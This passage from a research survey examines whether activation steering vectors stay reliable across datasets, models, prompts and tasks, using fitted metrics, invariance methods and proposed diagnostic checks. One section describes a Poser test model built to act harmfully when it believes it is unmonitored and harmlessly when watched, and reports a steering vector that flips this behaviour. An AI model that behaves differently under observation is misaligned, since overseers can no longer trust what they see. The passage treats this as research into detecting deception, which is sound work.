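*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in Llama 2 7B Chat. The study covered 36 datasets, using 250 questions to fit each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

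In a later thesis, Braun relates this variation to the geometry of the fitting data. A difference-in-means vector is the average of many individual activation differences, so it describes each of them well only if they point in roughly the same direction. Braun measured this alignment as the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences.

He also measured how well the vector separates activations for the target answer from activations for the other answer. Projecting each activation onto the vector's direction reduces it to one number. The discriminability index then compares the gap between the two groups of numbers with the spread inside each group:

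$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_{+} - \text{mean}_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_{+} + \text{var}_{-})}}$$

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is only 1. Adding the vector once moves each activation by the distance between the means. In the second case, that distance is no more than the ordinary variation within a group.

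Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. For the six easiest behaviours, steering raised $m$ by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on the type of prompt used for fitting, and 9.5% to 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way. For the six hardest behaviours, about half of the answers moved the wrong way, and some types of prompt produced vectors that lowered $m$ on average.

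The lengths of the vectors show the same pattern, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences are equally long, then

$$\frac{\text{length of each difference}}{\text{length of } v} = \frac{1}{\text{average cosine similarity with } v}$$

Braun found ratios of around 2 for the easiest behaviours and above 4 for the hardest. These correspond to average cosine similarities of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Anyone who has a steering vector can calculate this ratio before steering, with almost no extra computation.

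But high agreement doesn't guarantee reliable steering. Braun also fitted vectors by putting an instruction before each question, one version encouraging the behaviour and another discouraging it. The resulting differences agreed so closely that, for most datasets, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. When he tested these vectors on questions without instructions, they were no more reliable than the others. Between 29% and 43% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt.

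This is probably because the same instruction changes the activations in much the same way whatever question follows, whether or not that change controls the answer. A prompt with a very consistent effect on activations may therefore still be hard to replace with a vector. Agreement can help identify behaviours that are hard to steer with a given fitting method, but it's a poor way to choose between fitting methods.

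These measures also haven't been tested under much of a shift. Braun compared them with performance on new questions from the same datasets, always in the same test format, so this comparison doesn't show that they predict performance under a new system prompt.

### Changed models

A method that works on one model often fails on another, even when researchers fit a new vector for each. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of replacing the examples in a prompt with a vector. The tests covered 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

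Task vectors and function vectors both come from prompts that contain several solved examples. A task vector is the model's activation at one layer after reading such a prompt. Researchers use it to replace the activation on a new question without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads that seem to carry out the task, and researchers add it to the activation. If either method worked perfectly, the model would answer as accurately as it does with the examples in its prompt.

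The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy obtained with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

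These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination, and the tuned version also uses the best strength and number of heads. Even with these choices, a function vector failed to recover half the accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

The best settings differed a lot between models. In earlier work on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, using more than ten heads brought little improvement. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Function vectors worked better on average in models further trained for chat, while task vectors worked worse.

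Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' number of layers, vocabulary size, type of attention and other design features, but found no clear pattern. Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Otherwise, it seems hard to predict which settings a new model will need, or whether any will work.

They found a similar problem with DoLa, a method that changes a model's output probabilities by comparing its final layer with an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. The paper that introduced DoLa reported results only for the first Llama family.

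How easily a behaviour can be steered may be more consistent across models than how well a steering method works. Tan and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, then found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too. The rank correlation was 0.77, falling to 0.59 under the changed prompts. Results from one model may therefore help predict which behaviours will be hard to steer in another, even if the settings have to be found again.

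None of these results show whether an existing vector keeps working after its model is updated, because the researchers computed new vectors each time. In the fine-tuning experiments by Glass, Tucker and colleagues, which are closer to that situation, some edits lost their effect.

### From test questions to realistic ones

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) fitted steering vectors to multiple-choice questions in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. On new questions of the same kind, the vectors increased the target behaviour at coefficients up to about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model. Larger coefficients reduced the behaviour as the text turned into gibberish.

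Hao and colleagues then wrote 540 questions that resembled what people might ask, covering nine behaviours. One question about seeking power was whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. An unsteered Llama 3 70B scored each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. In both models, steering made no obvious difference to the average combined score across the nine behaviours.

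The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that every vector failed, because a strong effect on one behaviour could disappear in an average over nine. The combined score would also barely change if the behaviour rose by 20% and coherence fell by 17%. The questions differed from the fitting data in wording, subject and expected answer length all at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

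Using more prompt pairs to build the vector reduced side effects. With a coefficient of 2, a vector from a single pair lowered the 70B model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 60% relative to the unsteered model, while a vector from 89 pairs lowered it by 8.4%. The benefit of adding pairs levelled off at around 80 to 100. But averaging over many multiple-choice questions didn't produce vectors that clearly worked on realistic questions.

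### Steering summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had much more success with a different change of task. They built vectors from pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, using 100 samples per property. They then used the vectors to steer models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters.

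The vectors controlled the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries of all three kinds of document. For example, without steering, the smallest Llama model's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment score of −0.08, where negative scores mean a negative tone. The score rose to 0.20 with a steering coefficient of 1 and to 0.79 with a coefficient of 2. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27.

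Some of that improvement was misleading, because a summary can get a high sentiment score by reporting good news that isn't in the article. At coefficients beyond about 2 in either direction, summary quality fell sharply, and the models sometimes invented events to fit the requested tone. Steering for toxic language had almost no effect until the coefficient was large enough to damage the text badly, probably because the models' safety training counteracted it.

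Steering can also have side effects that appear only when the inputs change. Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering meant to reduce unnecessary refusals can pass ordinary checks and still make a model less safe on unusual inputs.

Combining weaker steering with a prompt avoided some of the damage to summaries. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the sentiment score by about 0.5 required a steering coefficient of about 1.5 without a prompt, but only 0.5 with one. Prompting alone hardly affected quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models but was about as effective in larger ones.

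Steering worked here but failed on the realistic questions, possibly because tone and reading level affect almost every sentence of a summary, while a tendency to seek power matters only at certain points in an answer. The fitting data also differed, which may matter too. Hao and colleagues took activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but the summarisation vectors came from ordinary text. Neither study separates these explanations.

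### Vectors trained on a single example

A steering vector trained on very narrow data can still work in other situations. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post summarising a paper, describes vectors trained on one prompt to make a chosen response more or less likely. One experiment used a model from Poser, a collection of models built by other researchers to test ways of detecting deception. In role-play scenarios, this model chooses a harmless action if the scenario suggests that someone is monitoring it and a harmful action otherwise.

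The best vector came from one monitored scenario. Adding it switched the model to the harmful action in 93.4% of other monitored scenarios, and subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action in 83.4% of unmonitored scenarios. The second result is more impressive because the training included no unmonitored scenarios.

Poser had tried difference-in-means vectors made from the monitored scenarios, and both adding and subtracting them led to harmful choices. The training objective may explain the contrast. A difference-in-means vector can reflect irrelevant differences, but a vector trained on the response has to change what the model chooses, so even one example can point towards the computation behind the choice.

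But the results varied with the training example. The 93.4% and 83.4% are for the best of the vectors tried, although the median vector also did well once the vectors were long enough. Results also varied widely in a second experiment, on refusal. Testing each vector on a handful of other prompts first seemed to help identify a good one. The monitored and unmonitored scenarios also came from the same dataset and had only two possible answers, so this was a narrower shift than the one Hao and colleagues tested.

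### Choosing the fitting data

Taking the vector from a better source might make steering more robust. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose using examples from the model's own fine-tuning data, on the theory that these examples shaped the behaviour. They tested this on refusal in Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. They also used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which starts from the same base model but has undisclosed fine-tuning data.

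Researchers computed a steering vector from each of seven datasets, using 128 examples of refusing and 128 of complying. They tested the vectors on prompts from five other benchmarks. The score is the share of prompts on which at least one steering strength switched the model between refusing and complying.

| Source of the vector | Part of Tülu's fine-tuning data | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
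|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, excluded examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that data from Tülu's fine-tuning produce stronger vectors. On Tülu, vectors from those data have a mean score of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the other four datasets. But the advantage is slightly larger on Llama, at 0.91 compared with 0.82, and Llama isn't known to have trained on any of these datasets. The two CoCoNot rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same source, and the CoCoNot examples left out of Tülu's training did just as well as those included.

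The choice of data matters, but the table gives little evidence that a model's own training data are special. The scores may instead differ because some datasets are more varied or separate refusing from complying more cleanly. The scoring is also generous, since it counts a vector as successful on a prompt if any of the tested strengths works.

When the fine-tuning data are secret, Bodin and colleagues suggest guessing which examples a model trained on. They prove that, under certain assumptions, even imperfect guesses help. Suppose half of a collection comes from the training data, and a test selects 80% of those examples and 10% of the rest. The share of examples from outside the training data then falls from 50% to 11%, which reduces the error they cause in each group's average activation to 22% of its original size.

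In practice, vectors made from the selected examples were competitive with vectors made from random selections of the same size on Tülu, but did worse than them on Llama.

### Adapting the strength to the input

A fixed strength can be too weak for one input and too strong for another, which is one reason strong edits damage text. In-Distribution Steering, a method by Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, chooses a new strength for every token. It first learns what activations look like on prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour. It then pushes as hard as it can without leaving that range:

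$$\alpha = \max\{a : d(h + a v) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centre of the target activations, adjusted for how much they normally vary in each direction. The limit $\epsilon$ is large enough to include 95% of the target activations. The method first compresses the activations to fewer dimensions so that the distances are meaningful.

Suppose the target activations centre on $(2, 0)$ with equal spread in both directions, the limit is a distance of 2 from that centre, and the vector is $v = (1, 0)$. An activation at $(-1, 0)$ gets a strength of 5, which moves it to the far edge of the allowed range at $(4, 0)$. An activation at $(3, 0)$ gets a strength of only 1, which moves it to the same point.

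Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models and seven datasets, and on three tasks that required longer answers. Their score is 1 when steering corrects every unwanted answer and negative when it makes answers worse. On the longer answers, each model averaged between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.26 to 0.41 for an ordinary vector with a coefficient of 1. The text was only slightly less natural.

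This shows that adapting the strength can help on familiar inputs, but the paper's main text includes no test on shifted ones. The rule also has an obvious weakness on shifted inputs, because it can apply a large edit even when no push along $v$ would bring the activation within the range. For example, if an unfamiliar prompt produces an activation at $(-1, 5)$, the method uses a strength of 3 to get it as close as possible. The edited activation is $(2, 5)$, which is still far outside the range. When an input is unlike anything the method was fitted on, it might be safer to leave the input alone or alert the user.

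The summarisation study tested a simpler rule that does not steer a token if its activation already lies further along the steering direction than the average target example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control. The vectors came from a different kind of text, so the study did at least test the rule under a change of task.

### Rules that imitate a prompt's changing strength

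Vogels and colleagues' comparisons also contain an accidental test of how well an adaptive rule transfers. They included a method called MERA, which sets the strength to

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda - v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right)$$

The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation already points along the vector. If it is below the threshold $\lambda$, the edit raises it to $\lambda$, and otherwise the method does nothing. Vogels and colleagues set $\lambda$ using a dataset of spam text messages and then used the method on other tasks.

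MERA often worked well, including on two of the three tasks with longer answers. On the third, refusal, it failed badly in several models. With Llama 3.1 8B, none of the answers showed the target behaviour. Their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely text is according to a language model, was 27.5, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary vector with a coefficient of 1. Vogels and colleagues attribute the failure to excessive steering strength. A threshold suited to spam messages may be far too high for a different vector. MERA's designers also didn't intend it mainly for long answers.

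This failure is relevant to PSR because PSR's strength rule, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)$, becomes MERA's rule when $w = -v/\lVert v \rVert^2$ and $b = \lambda/\lVert v \rVert^2$. PSR is less prone to this particular mistake because it fits $w$ and $b$ separately for each behaviour, but its threshold can also become unsuitable if a new context changes the typical value of $h \cdot w$.

The cross-language test by Yang, Jiang and colleagues directly measured how PSR performs under a shift, and the all-layer version did well. Translating a question may change $h \cdot w$ relatively little, especially if the model represents the same meaning similarly in different languages. A long conversation or a conflicting system prompt could change it much more, but that test included neither.

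## What would have to stay the same for steering to be trusted?

A new situation can disrupt more than PSR's threshold. An edit that imitates a prompt also relies on the direction of the prompt's effect, on how later layers respond, and on the prompt itself still working. If all of these stayed the same, the edit should keep working too. But whether each of them stays the same depends on which changes we mean.

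*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) uses an example from physics. The length of a rod is the same for every observer in Newton's physics, but in special relativity it depends on how fast the rod is moving relative to the observer, and only a particular combination of distance and time is the same for everyone. Length stopped being invariant because physicists had to allow for a wider set of changes.

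A claim about steering needs a limit on the situations it covers, like the limits economists build into super exogeneity and modest interventions. Someone could check whether an edit works in English and Korean, in conversations of up to fifty exchanges, with the current weights, but not whether it works in every possible situation.

Invariance also isn't worth much by itself. An edit with a strength of zero has exactly the same effect everywhere.

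### Searching for stable relationships

One way to find relationships that survive a set of changes is to collect data under several conditions and keep only what holds in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. They want to know which of several measured variables directly cause a target $Y$, and they assume that in every environment $e$

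$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F$$

The vector $X^e$ contains the candidate causes, and $\gamma$ contains their coefficients, which are zero for irrelevant candidates. The distribution of the candidates can change in any way between environments, but the coefficients must stay the same. The error $\varepsilon^e$ must also have the same distribution $F$ in every environment and be independent of the variables with nonzero coefficients. In a linear system without hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as no environment intervenes on $Y$ itself.

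The method, invariant causal prediction, tries every subset of the candidate variables. It rejects a subset if the coefficients or the size of the errors differ between environments, then returns only the variables that appear in every remaining subset. If each test has a 5% error rate, the result includes a false cause at most 5% of the time. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the method returns no causes.

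Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example that shows both why such a method is useful and how it can go wrong:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$$

Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 1. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have a variance of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second.

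The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $Y = X_1$ in both environments, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first. A rule that uses both variables cuts that error to 0.91 by putting nearly all the weight on $X_2$, so ordinary training would choose it. If something then fixed $X_2$ at a million, this rule would predict a $Y$ close to a million, while the rule based on $X_1$ would work as before.

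Invariant causal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because the noise in $Y$ also changes between environments. With enough data, it would reject every subset, including the correct one. With 100 observations from each environment, it would usually make the worse mistake of rejecting $X_1$ and keeping $X_2$. The coefficient on $X_2$ rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, while the error around $X_1$ doubles.

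Trying every subset is also impractical for activations. Even twenty candidates have more than a million subsets, and an activation in Llama 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers.

### Invariant risk minimization and its failures

Arjovsky and colleagues require less. The errors can differ between environments as long as the same predictor is the best one in all of them. Their method, invariant risk minimization, searches for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ that uses it:

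$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ is the best classifier on } \Phi \text{ in every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Suppose we want to tell cows from camels, and 80% of the cows in one set of photos are standing on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. The best use of the background then differs between the two sets, so a representation that includes it breaks the constraint. The shape of the animal doesn't have this problem.

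The constraint is hard to enforce, so the practical version replaces $w$ with a multiplier fixed at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \left.\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative shows whether making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

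PSR's overall strength, $\alpha$, is already such a multiplier. In the constructed example of a strength rule that stops fitting, $\alpha = 1$ gave the smallest copying error in the original setting. When unrelated variation in the reading rose to 1, the best value of $\alpha$ fell to 0.625. Checking whether a slightly different $\alpha$ would reduce the copying error is therefore an easy way to detect that a strength rule no longer fits.

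A predictor can pass this check and still rely on an input whose relationship to the label is unstable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studied a problem with a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no inputs. The first input matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the new environment. The table gives the losses.

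| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization, full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariant risk minimization, linear version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| No information (always predicts zero) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version, which the penalty approximates, did worse in the new environment than ordinary training. It used the unstable input in a way that no rescaling could improve, either in the two training environments or in the new one, so the check would not detect the problem even in the new environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

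The method can also fail when there are too few training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that in a simple linear setting it finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. If a hundred directions in the activations changed meaning between situations, we would need at least 101 environments. They also construct a nonlinear predictor that almost satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost perfectly in training, but gets nearly everything wrong in a sufficiently different environment where the unstable correlations reverse.

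Invariant risk minimization has done better in recent tests on text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a frozen language model, which is fairly close to fitting a strength rule on frozen activations. In nine experiments, they gave the classifier a misleading clue that was more reliable in one training environment than in the other, then reversed the clue in the test. Invariant risk minimization was 7 to 58 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training in every reversed test, but 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training data.

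This success depended on the researchers knowing which clue to vary. When the two training environments were identical, the method did no better than ordinary training, and it generally improved as the environments became more different. Grunenwald and colleagues also describe earlier work that found little benefit from treating natural genres of text as environments. Someone fitting a PSR edit should therefore vary whatever seems likely to break it, such as conversation length or a competing instruction, since more text from similar chats won't help much.

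### The direction of the prompt's effect

PSR assumes that a prompt pushes activations along one direction and that the current activation determines how strongly. For the edit to work in a new setting, both assumptions must still hold, later layers must respond to the edit as before, and the prompt must still produce behavior worth copying. A researcher with access to the model can check each of these four conditions by running the prompt and the edit on the same text.

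To check the direction, we can measure how much of the prompt's effect lies along the fitted vector $z$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2 \sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that the prompt makes to the activation at token $i$. Suppose $z = (0.5, 2)$ and the prompt originally changed every token's activation in exactly that direction, for a share of 1. If the prompt changes each activation by $(2, 0.5)$ in a new setting, the share falls to 0.22. An edit along $z$ would then have a relative error of 0.88 even at the best possible strength, which is hardly better than no edit.

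In real models the share will be below 1 from the start, so the important measure is how far it falls. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison between equivalent prompts gives a useful baseline. If moving to the new setting changes the direction no more than rewording the instruction does, the change is probably harmless.

This check works best for an edit at a single layer. For all-layer PSR, the relative error of the accumulated effect is a better guide. Training can spread the effect across layers differently than the prompt does, so a mismatch at one layer may not matter.

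### The strength rule and its range

The second condition is that the same activation still requires the same steering strength. The prompt's strength at token $i$ is $c_i = \Delta_i \cdot z / \lVert z \rVert^2$, and the rule's prediction is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_i \cdot w + b)$. The difference between the two is the rule's error. We can compare the mean and variance of these errors between settings, as Peters and colleagues do in the faster of their two tests.

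Both the average error and the variance of the errors need to be compared before and after the change. In the constructed example, the average error of the strength rule was zero both times, because pushes that were too strong cancelled out pushes that were too weak. But the variance of the errors rose from 0.20 to 0.68. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the rule still worked.

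The strength rule also leaves out most of the context. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem in systems that choose actions, such as drug doses, without seeing everything that affects the outcome. In its setup, the process that produces the outcome stays the same, but the relationship between the outcome and the visible variables can change because the hidden variables differ between environments.

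The strength rule could also rely on an effect of the prompt, as the bad predictor relied on $X_2$. The training text for sycophancy is already flattering, so a rule might learn to steer more strongly where the text is flattering, and then steer too weakly at the start of an answer to a plain question.

New activations also have to fall within the range that training covered. Lopez-Paz describes a network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may still fail on four-digit ones, because its training didn't determine how to handle them. Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every environment covers the full range of the visible variables. That assumption isn't justified for activations in a conversation ten times longer than any in the training data.

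A simple measurement is the share of tokens whose reading $A \cdot w + b$ lies outside the middle 98% of training readings. This share is 2% on the training data, so 30% in a new setting would be a clear warning. Readings above the training range are especially risky because PSR's strength has no upper limit. If the highest reading in training was 3, a reading of 6 produces a push twice as strong as any in training. The reading can also look normal when the activation is unusual in other directions, so it is worth checking how far the whole activation is from the training data too.

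A token outside the range doesn't show that the rule is wrong there. It shows that the fitting data provide no evidence either way.

### The response of later layers

An edit can match the prompt perfectly at one layer and still produce a different answer, because later layers turn the activation into text. To test the third condition, we can shift the activation by the same small amount along $z$ in both settings and measure how much this changes the odds of an answer that shows the behaviour.

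Whether the later layers seem to respond the same way to an edit depends on the scale of measurement. In the two-number model, the edit added exactly 2 to the log odds of a cheerful word on both prompts, so the later layers responded the same way. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other.) The chance of a cheerful word rose by 46 percentage points on one prompt and by only four on the gloomier one because the two prompts had different starting points. The third condition would have failed if the same edit had added 2 to the log odds in the old setting and 0.3 in the new one.

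Single-layer edits also need a check that later layers bring the relative error back below 1, because they depend on that correction. If the error stays above 1 in a new setting, the output might still look right for a while, but the edit would have lost the resemblance to prompting that was supposed to make it trustworthy.

### The prompt itself

All the measurements so far use the prompt as the standard, so they are of little use if the prompt no longer produces the wanted behaviour. With prompting, Mistral-7B followed only 62% of the formatting instructions on IFEval. An edit that copied the prompt's effect perfectly would have a relative error of zero, but the model would still fail to follow 38% of the instructions.

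To test this condition, we run the prompt in the new setting and score the answers the same way as before. This is worth doing first, because a large drop in the score changes how we interpret everything else.

Perfect imitation can even be harmful. If a user persuades the model to disregard its system prompt and the prompt's effect on the activations disappears, a perfect copy of that effect would disappear too. An edit that kept steering the model would be a better safeguard, even though it imitated the prompt poorly. PSR might do this in some cases because its training data include only examples where the prompt worked, but testing this requires measuring the model's behaviour rather than how well PSR imitates the prompt.

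The conditions aren't necessary for steering to work, either, as the likelihood-trained edits for formatting instructions showed. But if one of the first three fails, the prompt's track record is no longer a reason to trust the edit.

### Comparing the old edit with a new one

When steering gets worse in a new setting, refitting the edit there helps show why. Tan and colleagues' relative steerability is based on comparing the original edit with the refitted one, and adding the real prompt to that comparison helps explain cases where both edits do badly. The invented scores below are the percentage of answers in the new setting that show the wanted behaviour. The original edit scored 85% in the old setting.

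| Old edit | Refitted edit | Real prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 85% | 88% | Nothing important has changed |
| 40% | 85% | 88% | The fitted relationship has moved |
| 40% | 45% | 88% | The method is too simple for this setting |
| 40% | 42% | 45% | The prompt itself has failed |

In the second row, an edit of the same form can still capture the prompt's effect, but it needs different parameter values. We can find out which values changed by refitting one part at a time. We could start with the overall strength $\alpha$, then refit $w$ and $b$, and change the direction $z$ only if the earlier steps don't help.

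The third row resembles the formatting instructions whose effect a single direction per layer couldn't capture, even when the setting stayed the same. Weichwald and Peters make a related point about models of the brain. When such a model fails to generalise, it may include the wrong causes, or its variables may describe the system at the wrong level of detail. For PSR, a single token's activation may contain too little information to determine how strongly the prompt should act.

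Real results will often be mixed. In the constructed example, refitting repaired less than half of the damage, because the reading had also become noisier.

Some of the difference between an old edit and a new one will also be chance. Peters and colleagues' other test handles this for linear models. It fits the model on all the other environments, predicts the outcomes in the new one, and calculates

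$$\frac{D^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} D}{\hat\sigma^2\, n}$$

where $D$ contains the $n$ prediction errors in the new environment, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the error variance in the old ones, and $\Sigma_D$ allows for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to 1. In the constructed example, with plenty of fitting data, it would be about $0.68/0.20 = 3.4$. With 100 independent tokens, anything above about 1.24 would be significant at the 5% level.

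Tokens from the same response aren't independent, so treating them as if they were would make the test results look far more certain than they are. For PSR, it would be safer to compare whole responses and to refit the edit several times on different samples. Refitting in the original setting with the same number of examples would also be a useful control, because a new edit can perform badly just from a lack of data.

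The comparison should use the edits' performance and not their vectors, since very different vectors can match a prompt about equally well.

### A candidate law for prompts and steering

Refitting can show that a relationship has moved, but it would be better to have one that doesn't move. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a possible candidate. They suggest that prompts and steering both change a single quantity, the model's "belief" that a certain concept applies, such as a narcissistic persona. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, then

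$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{k}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the steering coefficient, and $N$ is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. The other symbols are constants. Because $k$ is less than 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

The equation treats the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior, which is how likely the persona was before any evidence. The steering term follows from assuming that the log odds are linear in the activation $h$, with the form $u \cdot h + b_0$ for some vector $u$ and constant $b_0$. Adding $m\,v$ to $h$ then adds $m\,(u \cdot v)$ to the log odds whatever $h$ was, so $a = u \cdot v$ is the same in every context.

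Suppose $b = -4$, $a = 1.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before the persona's answer becomes as likely as the alternative. With steering at $m = 1$, it needs seven. This steering adds 1.5 to the log odds regardless of the number of examples, but it raises the probability from about 2% to 8% with no examples and from 50% to 82% with 16.

If $a$ stayed the same, the third condition would hold, and we could measure how the unsteered model behaves in a new setting and calculate the effect of steering without trying it.

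Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas, using questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and steered with difference-in-means vectors at many strengths. They fitted the equation's constants on some of these strengths, then predicted the model's average answers at the others. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The equation also predicted how many examples the three smaller models would need to adopt the persona, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

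It did nearly as well on a task where the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96), and somewhat worse on traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

These are impressive results for an equation with four constants, but they cover few kinds of change. The left-out strengths came from the same range as the fitted ones, the types of question were the same, and the examples all supported the persona. The experiments didn't include a new language, a conflicting system prompt or a long conversation about something else.

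The equation also fails under strong steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, it held for coefficients between about −3 and 3 for three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the answers drifted towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Another problem is that the equation describes averages. In Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues' tests, which used similar two-option questions, steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way. That could not happen if steering added the same amount to the log odds on every question, so the effect must vary from question to question. The average could therefore change in a setting with a different mix of questions.

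The direction may also depend on the context. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with and without examples, and adding the first example made the vector much less similar to the one computed without any. After they scaled the vectors to the same length, the ones computed with examples also had weaker effects, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A stronger test would estimate $a$ in one group of settings, such as short English chats, and keep it fixed in a very different group, such as long Korean conversations with a competing system prompt. In the second group, the researcher would measure only the unsteered answers, predict the steered ones, and then check the prediction for each question.

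## Can tests of a model's outputs show that those conditions hold?

Most people who steer a model test only its outputs. These tests can show that steering fails in some setting, and they can put an upper bound on how often it fails in the settings they sample. They can't show that the edit's direction, the rule that sets its strength and the response of later layers have each stayed the same, because different combinations of the three can produce the same text.

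Suppose an edit of strength 1 raises the log odds by 2. The log odds would also rise by 2 if the strength rule had drifted and now set the strength to 2, while the later layers had become half as responsive. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart. But if the later layers then return to normal, the drifted edit raises the log odds by 4, twice as much as intended.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different observations. In this example, the product of strength and response is identifiable from the outputs, but neither factor is identifiable separately. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, has the same effect on the outputs for every prompt and every steering strength.

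### The null-space argument

Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors fail this test. Their proof starts from a linear approximation. For a small edit to the activation $h$, the logits $o$ change by roughly

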